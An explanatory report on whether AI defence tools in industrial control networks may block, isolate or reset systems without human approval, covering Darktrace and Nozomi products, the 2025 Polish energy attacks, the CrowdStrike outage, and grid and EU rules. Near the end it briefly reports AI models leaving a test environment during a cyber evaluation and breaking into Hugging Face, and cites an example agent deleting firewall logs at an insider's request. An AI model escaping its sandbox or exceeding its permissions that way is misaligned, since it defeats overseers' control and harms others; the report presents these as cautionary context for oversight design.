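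The figures describe SOCs in general. Nearly half the respondents came from cybersecurity, banking and technology companies, and the question covered all machine learning, including detectors without a language model. Only 16% said their SOC covered all their at-risk industrial and other connected devices, and 29% said it covered some of them. A vendor, Horizon3.ai, sponsored the survey. Kohgadai's survey counted pilots separately, which is probably why it found only 40% running AI in the SOC, about half of Crowley's 79%.

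Crowley worries most about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". This applies particularly to products that vendors market to staff without OT experience, who could benefit most from a good draft but are least able to tell when the draft is poor.

### Whether the analyst still makes the decision

Dragos says the person responsible for protecting a plant "must own the final decision". Nozomi Networks' *Responsible AI Disclaimer* (2025) makes customers responsible for reviewing the output and for all final decisions. These statements establish who is accountable and protect the vendor, but they can't ensure that the analyst exercises any judgement.

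Crowley doesn't report how often analysts accept an assistant's draft, and a high rate would prove little by itself. Suppose five of an assistant's 100 drafts are wrong. One analyst checks the drafts and rejects four of the wrong ones and one good one, while another rejects five at random. Both accept 95 drafts, but the first accepts one wrong draft and the second probably accepts four or five.

| | Analyst who checks | Analyst who rejects at random |
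|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 4 | 0.25 on average |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 1 | 4.75 on average |

Two analysts may both accept 95% of an assistant's drafts even though only one of them is making decisions. The acceptance rate is even less informative because attacks are rare. If 1% of alerts are real and the assistant calls every alert harmless, a careful analyst will still accept 99 of every 100 drafts, and her judgement will change the outcome only for the remaining one. An operator could test whether analysts are exercising judgement by inserting drafts it knows to be wrong, or by asking a second analyst to judge some alerts without seeing the draft.

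Checking an assistant's draft takes time and independent evidence. Kohgadai reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day. One analyst handling them all in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each, which is enough to read a draft but often too little to reach someone at a pumping station. If she looks only at the records the assistant selected, she can't tell whether it left one out. General research on over-reliance suggests that people check less as a tool proves reliable. Thapa and colleagues therefore argue that operators have to design and practise human control instead of assuming that a right to overrule the software is enough.

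The assistant also influences decisions that the analyst never sees. Vantage IQ continually reorders alerts by importance, and an alert that stays at the bottom of a long list is in effect dismissed. Darktrace's 90 million investigations produced 3 million incidents for people to review. One incident can combine several investigations, so the difference isn't the number the software dismissed, but people probably never read most of the investigations. The software decides what happens to the alerts no one reads, even at a company that requires human approval for every block.

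Reading a random sample of the low-ranked alerts would reveal common mistakes but probably not rare ones. If one of 1,000 low-ranked alerts is real, an analyst who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A fixed rule can keep the most dangerous cases from being missed, for example by sending every alert about a write command from a new device to a person, whatever rank the model gives it.

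## Blocking and isolating without human approval

Some defence software already blocks programs and connections without human approval. Most of the documented cases involve office networks and Windows computers, not the controllers that run industrial processes, and some of the mechanisms use no AI. *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* (Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar, 2025), a review of more than 140 papers, found that outside security, too, AI mostly detects and interprets anomalies, while human experts still decide what to do about them.

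### From quarantining a file to resetting a controller

An intruder at the water works might plant a malicious file on an operator's computer, control it from an outside address and open a remote session to reach the pump's PLC. Software could intervene at each step. The table lists five responses, ordered roughly by how much each could harm the physical process if made in error. The two Polish plants in the table were targets of an attack in December 2025.

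| Response | Possible harm if mistaken | Who offers it | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file or stop a program | The operator loses a program until someone restores it | Nozomi Networks; ordinary endpoint protection | Windows machines at a large Polish heat-and-power plant |
| Block an outside address | A vendor or remote site loses contact | Darktrace, through a firewall | Not separated in Darktrace's figures |
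| Cut a remote session | A repair stops halfway | Darktrace's connection blocks should do it | Not separated in Darktrace's figures |
| Isolate a workstation | Operators may lose view and control | Darktrace, also through Microsoft Defender or CrowdStrike | An office laptop during a ransomware attack |
| Reset a controller | The process stops and logs disappear | Not among either vendor's listed responses | Staff at a smaller Polish plant, by hand |

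The order can change from site to site. Isolating a spare workstation does no harm, while blocking an outside address could cut off a pumping station that reports over a public network. Resetting a controller ranks last at almost every site, because the controller has to stop before it can restart. Researchers have trained experimental agents to reset computers in simulated networks.

### Darktrace's settings and human-confirmation mode

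Darktrace's narrowest response blocks one kind of connection, such as all outgoing file transfers from a particular device. A broader one enforces the device's "pattern of life", allowing only activity that the software classifies as normal for that device or similar ones. The broadest blocks all the device's traffic. The software can also instruct a firewall to block particular addresses, or isolate a computer through the Microsoft or CrowdStrike security program installed on it.

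Enforcing normal behaviour seems well suited to a plant, because the SCADA server could go on polling the PLC while the software refused anything new. But the block would inherit the baseline's errors. It would still let through an ordinary stop command from a hijacked workstation, and it might block a rare emergency command. Blocking by port, the number that identifies a network service, is also crude on a control network. Modbus normally uses port 502 for both reading and writing, so a block meant to stop a hostile command would also stop the readings the operator needs.

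Customers can restrict automatic responses to certain times, devices or events. For plants, Darktrace offers settings by device, type of device or subnet (a section of the network). For each, the software can act fully autonomously or in human-confirmation mode, where it proposes a response and waits for a person to approve it. The water works could let the software act alone on the billing network and require approval for the SCADA server. It could also rule out any automatic response against the PLCs.

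Darktrace promises autonomous containment on its OT product page, but in the page's FAQ it recommends passive monitoring for plants, because even a brief disruption can affect safety. The promise and the advice are compatible if operators use the automatic responses mainly on IT systems.

Darktrace says that 85% of its customers use detection and autonomous response together, and that many start by requiring human confirmation and switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks. The 85% includes customers in both modes and does not distinguish plants from offices, so it can be accurate even though only 14% of security teams in the company's own survey let AI act independently.

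Darktrace's *Global Telecom Provider* (2025) describes how one infrastructure operator, an anonymous telecom company, uses Darktrace's software. At first a person had to confirm the software's actions, but the company now lets it neutralise threats by itself after hours. Over three months the software resolved 2,671 of 2,776 investigations without passing them to an analyst. Many of these may have ended with the finding that nothing was wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often the software blocked something. The company's security chief also wants autonomous defence for mobile networks that sometimes lose contact with the rest of the company, because a request for approval might not reach anyone.

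Two other accounts describe attacks that spread while the software waited for approval. In one, XorDDoS malware infected a customer in the early hours, when Darktrace believes there was probably nobody around to approve the response. In the other, a hijacked server at a public body sent a malicious file to about 280 devices. Darktrace had detected the activity, but the customer's settings required human confirmation for any action.

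The software can also start with a mild response and then escalate. In a ransomware attack that came through servers running Kaseya's IT management software, Darktrace first limited an infected laptop to its normal behaviour for five minutes, which stopped it from encrypting more files over the network. Darktrace then quarantined the laptop for 24 hours because its activity closely resembled ransomware. A day offline could be more disruptive for the only operator screen at a water works than for an office laptop, because staff might have to go out to read the levels.

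All these accounts come from the vendor, which has much more reason to publicize attacks that its software stopped or could have stopped than blocks that interrupted legitimate work. They show that waiting for approval can be harmful, but not how often acting without it would have been a mistake.

### Stopping malicious programs on plant computers

Blocking can also happen on the computer itself. On 28 October 2025, Nozomi Networks added automatic blocking to Arc, its security program for plant computers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nozomi Networks brings automated threat prevention to OT environments with Arc update* (2025). Arc is meant for the machines around the controllers, such as operators' screens, engineering workstations and SCADA servers.

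Nozomi Networks' *Nozomi Arc Adds Flexible Automated Threat Prevention for OT Endpoints* describes three modes for Arc. Detection mode only raises alerts. Quarantine mode stops a malicious file from running and keeps it for an analyst to examine, delete or restore. Delete mode removes the file immediately. If Arc mistook part of the SCADA software for malware, quarantine could leave the operator without a working screen until somebody restored the file, while deletion could mean reinstalling the software.

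Arc compares files with descriptions of known threats and applies written rules to behaviour on the computer. It therefore needs no learned baseline or language model to act alone, but it may miss new malware, as other signature-based tools may.

Nozomi Networks lets customers choose the mode, but the announcement includes no figures on which one they choose. Andrea Carcano, the company's co-founder, told SecurityBrief Asia that automation tools designed for IT "aren't safe or viable" in plants, and that the company intends to extend automatic prevention to the rest of its platform.

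### When acting alone is worth the cost

The blocking rule in the discussion of accuracy counted only the cost of a wrong block. But an isolated workstation is out of use even when the alert is real. A slightly stricter rule counts the cost every time, so that software should act alone only if

p × L > C

As before, p is the chance that the alert is real and L is the loss prevented. C is now the cost of acting. The figures below are invented, except for p, which is the 1% precision of the earlier example plant. L is the same in both columns because an intruder might use the office laptop to reach the plant.

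| | Controller | Office laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the alert is real (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Loss prevented (L) | €5,000,000 | €5,000,000 |
| Expected benefit (p × L) | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Cost of acting (C) | €200,000 | €200 |
| Better choice | Wait | Act |
| Act if p is above | 4% | 0.004% |

The detector is equally unreliable in both cases, and only the cost of acting differs. Isolating the laptop would be worthwhile if an intrusion would cause a loss of more than €20,000, even if the laptop gave the intruder no route to the plant. For the controller, the operator would need either an alert at least four times as reliable or a cheaper action, such as blocking one connection to the controller instead of stopping it.

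The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a person could also check the alert first. Let D be the extra loss while everyone waits for that check. If the person always judges correctly and the check itself costs nothing, acting alone is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

For the laptop, the right-hand side is €198. If an analyst can check the alert within ten minutes and the intruder could do €5,000 of extra damage in that time, the left-hand side is €50, so waiting is better. If the alert comes at 3 a.m. and nobody will see it until 8 a.m., D might be €2 million, which makes the left-hand side €20,000. This supports the telecom company's choice to let the software act alone after hours.

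The rule also treats every alert as a separate case. If ten of 1,000 alerts are real but all concern the same intruder, the rule counts the same €5 million loss ten times. It leaves out the chance that the action fails because the intruder has another way in. An intruder who knows what triggers a block can also fake an attack from the operator's workstation to make the software cut the operator off. An average in euros is a poor guide where a mistake could injure someone, so engineers would have to rule out actions that carry this risk before comparing costs.

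C is also hard to estimate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) covers software that runs prepared responses to alerts. It warns that a badly configured system may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the user or machine and disrupt services. It considers such automation usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. Those organisations often have nobody to approve a block at night.

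### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. Automatic protection stopped the malware at the heat and power plant, but the attackers damaged controllers and some operators' computers at the wind and solar farms.

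At the heat-and-power plant, the attackers had taken over an account that could distribute software to the whole Windows network. They used it to spread a wiper, a program that destroys data by overwriting files. The antivirus software did not recognise the wiper, but the plant also had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches what programs do on a computer and can stop them. The EDR software used canary files, decoys that trigger an alert when a program starts to change them. The wiper was already running on more than 100 machines when the EDR software halted the overwriting. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also failed.

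The EDR product came from the security company ESET, which counts three versions of the wiper and believes its software interfered with all of them. As the vendor, ESET has an interest in this conclusion, but CERT Polska independently confirms that the block worked.

This case clearly supports letting defensive software act without human approval. Few legitimate programs have a reason to alter a decoy file, so an alert is much more likely to be real than one from a general anomaly detector. Stopping an unknown program does little harm, whereas delay would have allowed serious damage because the wiper overwrote only parts of larger files to work faster. The case is weaker evidence for using AI, since detecting changes to a decoy file doesn't require a learned model.

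The protection also had limits. The EDR software had detected a probable password theft at the plant months earlier, yet an intruder was active there again in late 2025. CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same intruder. The attackers also started one server with a different operating system and used that system to overwrite parts of the server's disks. Security software installed in Windows cannot stop this because Windows is not running.

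At some of the wind and solar farms, the same wiper damaged data on operators' computers. CERT Polska does not mention endpoint protection blocking it there. Some other computers survived because they had a different administrator password, which the attackers could not guess.

The attackers also loaded corrupted firmware onto many of the farms' controllers, which made them restart endlessly. All of these controllers still had a default account, which the attackers used to log in. Some of the controllers could check the digital signature of new firmware and automatically reject a forgery, but nobody had switched this function on. Using it would have caused almost no disruption to operations, although a flaw in the function might have let the attackers bypass it.

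A detector that blocks traffic through a firewall might not have helped either. At each farm, one device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote access. The attackers had administrator rights on the devices that CERT Polska analysed, so they could have removed any block.

The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. A mistaken automatic block on the same links would also have cut remote control, but would have left the equipment intact and been much easier to reverse. For such a site, briefly cutting a link may do far less harm than stopping a controller.

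CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a second heat-and-power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. The attackers went from a wind farm through a private mobile network to a plant controller that communicated with the grid operator. From there they reached three Siemens PLCs. According to the plant's staff, the attackers switched the PLCs to stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but the staff responded quickly and customers kept their heat and electricity.

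At first nobody recognised the attack, and the company blamed a contractor's engineers because maintenance was under way. Staff reset the PLCs to factory settings and loaded backups of their programs. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, which not even Siemens could recover. Staff began the recovery at about 7.30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10.10. An automatic reset would also have destroyed evidence, and an intruder who still had access could have stopped the controllers again.

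Blocking the connection would have been a better response. The attackers scanned the network on 21 December and connected to the three PLCs on 25 December, four days before the shutdown. If the hijacked controller had no legitimate reason to contact those PLCs, a fixed rule could have blocked its messages with little disruption to the process. CERT Polska recommends such rules, which permit only the connections the plant needs. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that the mobile-network setting that let the attackers in was common in Poland and, to CERT Polska's knowledge, is widely used abroad.

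### The CrowdStrike update failure

The cost rule also assumes that mistakes happen one machine at a time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint protection crashed 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that the outage took television stations off air, disrupted air travel and led hospitals to cancel appointments.

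CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The company's program on each computer regularly receives files with new patterns to look for. One type of pattern had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Testing missed the mismatch, partly because every earlier pattern of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July a new file required a specific match in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data in memory and crashed. The crash took down the whole computer because part of the program ran in the kernel, the core of Windows.

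Software needs deep access to a computer to stop malicious programs early, and a fault in software with that access can crash the computer. The CrowdStrike failure was a fault of this kind, not an AI error or a mistaken response to a suspected attack. CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from the AI in its program.

The update was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it did not repair the machines that had crashed. Each had to be repaired manually, according to Nozomi Networks' *The CrowdStrike Outage*. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure. If each machine cost €200, an invented figure, the total for 8.5 million machines would be €1.7 billion. The true cost of losing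 an operator's screen or a hospital computer could be much higher.

Plants also had problems, though these attracted less attention. In Control Global's *CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Stuxnet demonstrated the cyber fragility*, the control-system engineer Joe Weiss writes that the failure affected Windows-based operator screens, engineering workstations and archives of plant data. At the water works, the PLC would have kept regulating the tower's level, but the operator could have lost the ability to see it. A plant that relied on the same program to isolate infected machines would have lost that defence on every machine that crashed.

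CrowdStrike has since begun releasing new content in stages, pausing after each to check for problems, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. Nozomi Networks says Arc runs mostly outside the Windows kernel and seldom changes anything there. This makes Arc less likely to crash the whole computer, but it does not protect against a bad detection rule. If a rule misidentified a common SCADA program as malware, every plant using that rule in quarantine mode could lose the program at about the same time.

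Weiss argues that plants should test updates away from production and wait at least several days before installing them. A plant with two operator screens could also update one first. Waiting leaves a plant without the newest detection rules for those days, which matters most when an attack uses malware the vendor has only just identified. Waiting would have made little difference against the wiper in Poland, which was new to everyone. The canary files worked there because they reacted to what the program did and didn't need an update describing it.

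## What laws, standards and official guidance require

The main North American grid rules and EU laws on the subject do not forbid a plant from letting AI block a connection without a person's approval. Most of the pressure to keep a person involved comes from official advice, which operators do not have to follow. Technical standards set stricter limits on the harm a security tool may do, but they bind an operator only where a law, contract or regulator requires them.

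### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published principles for using AI in operational technology (OT). Four pieces of their advice would limit an AI defence tool.

| Advice | What the tool should not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | Let a language model decide whether a pump can safely keep running | Summarise and rank alerts |
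| Limit active control without a human in the loop | Send commands to a PLC on its own judgement | Recommend a command to the engineer on shift |
| Push data out of the plant | Keep a permanent connection into the control network | Analyse a copy of the data outside |
| Keep a fallback that uses no AI | Become something the plant cannot run without | Work alongside fixed rules and manual operation |

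The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They use "safety" only for physical safety, which means protecting people and property from the industrial process. The advice therefore does not cover a language model that dismisses an alert, because that is a security decision. Blocking a command is harder to classify. The tool at the water works is unlikely to hurt anyone by blocking a contractor's laptop, but blocking the stop command after a main has burst affects safety, even if the block was made for security reasons.

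The advice on active control is softer, since the agencies ask operators to "limit" it rather than rule it out. They give two reasons, safety and the risk that AI will be too slow for the strict timing of a control system. They do not define active control. A cautious operator would probably include a tool that drops messages to a PLC, because this changes what the PLC does even though the tool sends it no command. Disconnecting a computer in the billing office would hardly qualify. In their overview of AI uses by Purdue level, the agencies even list "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" as an example at the business levels, though they do not describe such a system.

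The agencies' advice on data transfer may restrict an AI tool more than their advice on human approval does. They prefer designs in which the plant sends out data or summaries and the AI system has no standing access to the plant, with one-way transfer where the data goes to business networks. Like a detector behind a data diode, such a tool cannot reach a controller, even if the engineer on shift approves the action. It could still close a firewall on the business side of the boundary, because that requires no access to the control network.

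Operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also want AI to fail without disrupting critical operations. This suggests that a tool in the path of control messages should let traffic through when it fails. Staff also need to keep their manual skills so that they can run the plant without the AI.

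Some of the advice supports measuring a detector in the plant where it will work. Operators should know how many false positives to expect and how that compares with the rate of real events. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell whether the software or an engineer blocked a connection.

All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies state that the document does not "impose requirements" or override existing legal obligations. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine agencies, worded the main points even more mildly in its press release. NSA (2025) recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions" and pushing data out "where appropriate". Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which both sell automatic blocking, contributed to the guidance, as did BP, Cisco and others. The agencies do not report what each company contributed, so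 it is impossible to tell whether vendors influenced the wording.

A vendor that wanted to prove its AI was safe enough to act alone would also have few suitable standards to test it against. The agencies note that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

### Advice on agents and on isolating systems

The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) followed in May 2026 with guidance on agentic AI. It covers IT environments and refers operators to the December principles for governance in OT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A strict reading of this advice would keep agents away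 from most of a control network.

The same document can also be read less strictly. Its examples of riskier actions that need a person's approval are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Blocking an intruder is not among them. Operators are supposed to classify each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily they can reverse it. By that test, an agent could probably disconnect an office laptop for an hour without approval, but not the only SCADA server.

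The agencies suggest that several AI agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. They add a human approver only when the stakes are high, so even this cautious guidance allows some actions that no person has approved. But agents built on the same model may share its errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an action is right.

An agent should also be unable to change its own privileges, and any request to delete logs should require a person's approval. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, and the evidence in the logs is lost. A defence agent is at least as exposed, since it needs access to logs to do its job and some of the text it reads comes from attackers.

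Two later notices responded to incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. In one incident, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026, models left their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless called agentic AI a potentially "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy only as confidence grows, with a person approving high-impact actions and able to halt the agent.

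The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC accepts that some agents will run with a human only supervising them or not involved at all, but asks for human oversight in higher-risk uses, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It says agents should always run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, and by default should have only the network connections they need. These connections largely determine how far a defence agent can act. For example, an agent that cannot reach the firewall's control interface cannot use the firewall to block traffic.

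The NCSC also suggests running agents only during office hours at first, then extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Darktrace's telecom customer did the opposite and let the software act alone only after hours. Both approaches make sense because they address different risks: the NCSC is worried about an agent misbehaving with nobody watching, while the telecom company was worried about an attacker.

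The NCSC says operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. In a plant, staff would also need a quick way to restore any connections a defence agent has blocked, because halting the agent does not unblock them.

CISA addressed containment in plants more directly in its April 2026 guide to zero trust, an approach that checks every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The guide is mainly for US government bodies, though any operator can use it. CISA warns that security software on plant computers may interfere with operators' work or with safety-critical processes unless someone carefully limits what it can block. It also says that incident plans should define when and where to disconnect systems and name who has the authority to do it. Security staff should agree with operators on which functions can continue in isolation, and for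 how long.

CISA assigns disconnection to "pre-authorized personnel", which suggests that a person should do it, not software. But those people could agree in advance on a narrow automatic rule, such as letting software cut the plant's link to the business network if ransomware appears on that network. This would arguably respect the purpose of the advice, because the people who know the process would have made the decision before the incident.

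### Standards that protect the process from the security tool

The NIST handbook by Stouffer and colleagues is voluntary for private operators. Besides giving advice on weighing automated responses, it adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to OT. Under the adapted controls, organisations should make sure that monitoring tools do not harm the control system's performance. A tool that slowed a controller by querying it too often would fail this test even if it blocked nothing.

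IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. One part, IEC 62443-3-3 (2013), sets technical requirements for whole systems. It defines an essential function as one needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment under control. Security measures "shall not adversely affect essential functions" of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports it. This rule applies whether a signature, a neural network or a person triggers the block.

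Several more specific requirements follow from it, and some of them would stop particular responses by a defence tool:

- The tool may not lock an account that staff use for essential functions, even temporarily. If an intruder steals the password of the operator who runs the pumps, the software has to find some other way to stop the intruder.
- It may not prevent a safety instrumented system from acting. A check on a user's identity, for example, must never delay an emergency shutdown.
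- Essential functions have to continue when the protection at a zone's boundary closes and cuts the zone off.

The last requirement favours automatic blocking because it puts the burden on the plant, which must be able to run on its own for a time, rather than on the tool. At its higher security levels, the standard also requires an "island mode", in which the control system can stop all communication across its boundary, for instance during an attack on the business network. A waterworks built to this standard could let software cut the link to the billing office with little risk to the water supply. The higher levels also require the boundary to block all traffic if its protection fails. The opposite suits a tool inside the plant, because stopping all traffic there could leave the pumps without commands.

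Under the exception for risk assessments, an operator can justify an automatic response that interrupts an essential function by documenting that the alternative would be worse at its particular plant. The standard does not require a person to approve each block.

### The North American grid rules

The binding rules that come closest to AI defence apply to the power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid and the larger power plants and control centres connected to it. In the United States these standards become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's order *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a new standard on monitoring inside control networks. Earlier rules concentrated on keeping intruders out at the perimeter, which FERC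 considered a gap because a trusted vendor or employee could bring a threat inside.

NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires utilities to collect data on network activity, use at least one method to detect anomalies and evaluate what they find "to determine further action(s)". Utilities choose the method. They could use machine learning, since a learned baseline counts as evidence of compliance, or they could use a list of permitted connections. NERC does not specify whether a person or software must do the evaluating, and it neither requires nor forbids automatic blocking. FERC describes this kind of monitoring as collection, detection and analysis, without mentioning a response.

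The standard requires a utility to keep the data on an anomaly at least until it has dealt with the anomaly, and to protect that data from unauthorised deletion or changes. If an agent deleted such records to save space, the utility could be in breach.

These duties have not yet begun. FERC's order took effect on 2 September 2025, but Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* puts the start about three years after the order (roughly 2028), with two more years for many utilities (roughly 2030). The date depends on the type of system, according to *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey* from MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee the grid.

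The standard's scope is also narrow. NERC sorts control systems by how much harm their loss could do to the grid. The standard covers high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems only if outsiders can reach them through a two-way network connection. It leaves out low-impact systems, most local distribution equipment, and communication links between separate protected networks. FERC has ordered NERC to add the systems that control electronic and physical access, because an intruder who takes one over can enter the protected network as trusted traffic. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025) accompanies a draft that adds them. The draft keeps the wording on evaluating anomalies, so the wider scope would not change what software may do in response.

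An older standard on change control, CIP-010, comes closer to requiring human approval. Version 4 requires utilities to record the firmware or operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches of each covered system. Somebody with the authority to do so must approve any change that departs from this baseline. The utility must also work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and check them afterwards. For high-impact systems, it generally has to test the change first.

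Under the change-control rule, an AI agent therefore may not install a patch or new firmware on a covered SCADA server just because it has found a weakness. A temporary firewall block on one outside address appears to fall outside the rule, since it changes none of the items in the inventory. It is less clear whether a utility could authorise a class of changes in advance and let an agent carry them out. An auditor would at least want to see who had approved the class and how the utility had checked the results.

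The rules can also apply to the defence tool itself. A tool that blocks traffic at the perimeter of a protected network would seem to belong in NERC's category of electronic access control or monitoring systems, so new versions of its software would also need authorisation. For a product that updates itself from the vendor's cloud, this could be a more serious obstacle than any rule about AI.

Grid regulators do not generally object to machines that act alone. *CIP-015-1* applies to some systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more of customers' demand "without human operator initiation" to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing. Engineers can calculate in advance when such a system will act, because it responds to measured quantities such as frequency or voltage. A learned detector is much harder to predict, but NERC has not made a rule against it for that reason.

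### NIS2 in the European Union

The NIS2 Directive (2022) covers most medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, drinking water, waste water and parts of manufacturing, among other sectors. EU member states must write it into national law. Covered organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage cyber risks, including measures to handle incidents and keep services running. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

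NIS2 does not ban automatic blocking or require human approval. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, encourage using AI to detect and prevent attacks. Recitals are not binding on their own, but they make it hard to argue that the directive is meant to discourage AI defence.

The law limits autonomous action by holding organisations responsible for the outcome. Under NIS2, an organisation's management must approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and national law must allow managers to be held liable for failures. A mistaken block could also have to be reported, because NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services. If a defence tool cut off a pumping station and left a town without water, the operator would probably owe the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, just as it would after an attack. An operator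 could also be faulted under the same law for doing too little. If ransomware spread for five hours while the software waited for approval from someone who was asleep, a regulator might ask whether requiring human approval was an appropriate measure at that site.

NIS2 can also give voluntary standards some legal weight. When organisations choose security measures, they must take account of the state of the art and, where applicable, relevant European and international standards. A regulator could reasonably refer to IEC 62443 when assessing a plant. If a tool had locked out the person running the pumps, the plant's operator would then have to explain why it had departed from the standard.

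### How the EU AI Act treats cybersecurity tools

The EU AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. This definition on its own might include a defence tool that can isolate a controller, because a wrong decision could cause physical damage.

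Under Recital 55, however, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. A recital cannot override the Act's articles, but courts use recitals to interpret them. A product that only looks for intruders in network traffic therefore very probably falls outside the high-risk category, even if it can block connections.

Much depends on the word "solely". The same recital lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components. Some anomaly detectors check pressures and levels as well as network traffic, and their vendors recommend them to both maintenance staff and security teams. If a vendor advertised such a product as a way to prevent burst pipes, it would be hard to argue that its only purpose was cybersecurity. The intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and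 technical documentation, so a claim in a brochure could affect the product's legal status.

Even a high-risk classification would not require human approval before the tool acts. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output and stopping them. In many cases, a person who supervises the tool and can intervene (a "human on the loop") could meet this requirement. The provider would also have to manage risks, keep logs and show suitable accuracy and robustness. The operator would have to assign oversight to competent staff.

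None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the infrastructure uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, the amendment moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

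### How much of the restraint is binding

The table shows the difference between advice and law for particular actions, assuming that software takes each one without a person's approval.

| Action by the software | Official advice | IEC 62443-3-3 | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a laptop at the plant's edge | Limit the block and plan it with operators | Allowed if essential functions continue | No specific rule |
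| Locks the account that runs the pumps | Limit the block and plan it with operators | Not allowed | No specific rule |
| Restarts a working controller | Get approval first | Needs a supporting risk assessment if it interrupts an essential function | No specific rule |
| Installs firmware on a major grid control system | Get approval first | Needs a supporting risk assessment if it interrupts an essential function | CIP-010 requires authorisation |
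| Deletes records of an unresolved anomaly | Get approval first | Systems must protect audit records from unauthorised deletion | CIP-015-1 forbids it on covered grid networks, from about 2028 |

Only the last two rows contain specific legal limits. These protect configurations and evidence on the larger parts of the North American grid, but they would not stop a tool from cutting a connection. In the EU, NIS2 holds operators responsible for the consequences of a block but does not specify who must approve it, and the AI Act places few requirements on tools used purely for security.

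Almost all the limits on automatic blocking are therefore voluntary. Plant managers are still likely to observe them, since few would want to explain after an accident why they had ignored guidance from nine government agencies. But the law seldom requires an operator to keep its AI at the "recommend" level, and an operator that wants to give the software more authority over connections will usually have to persuade its own engineers before it has to persuade a regulator.

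## Whether human approval works at the speed of attacks

In Darktrace's survey, 70% of security teams let AI act only with a person's approval. That rule protects a plant only if the person responds before the intruder does damage and can tell whether blocking the activity the AI has flagged would help or harm the plant.

### One alert, from detector to action

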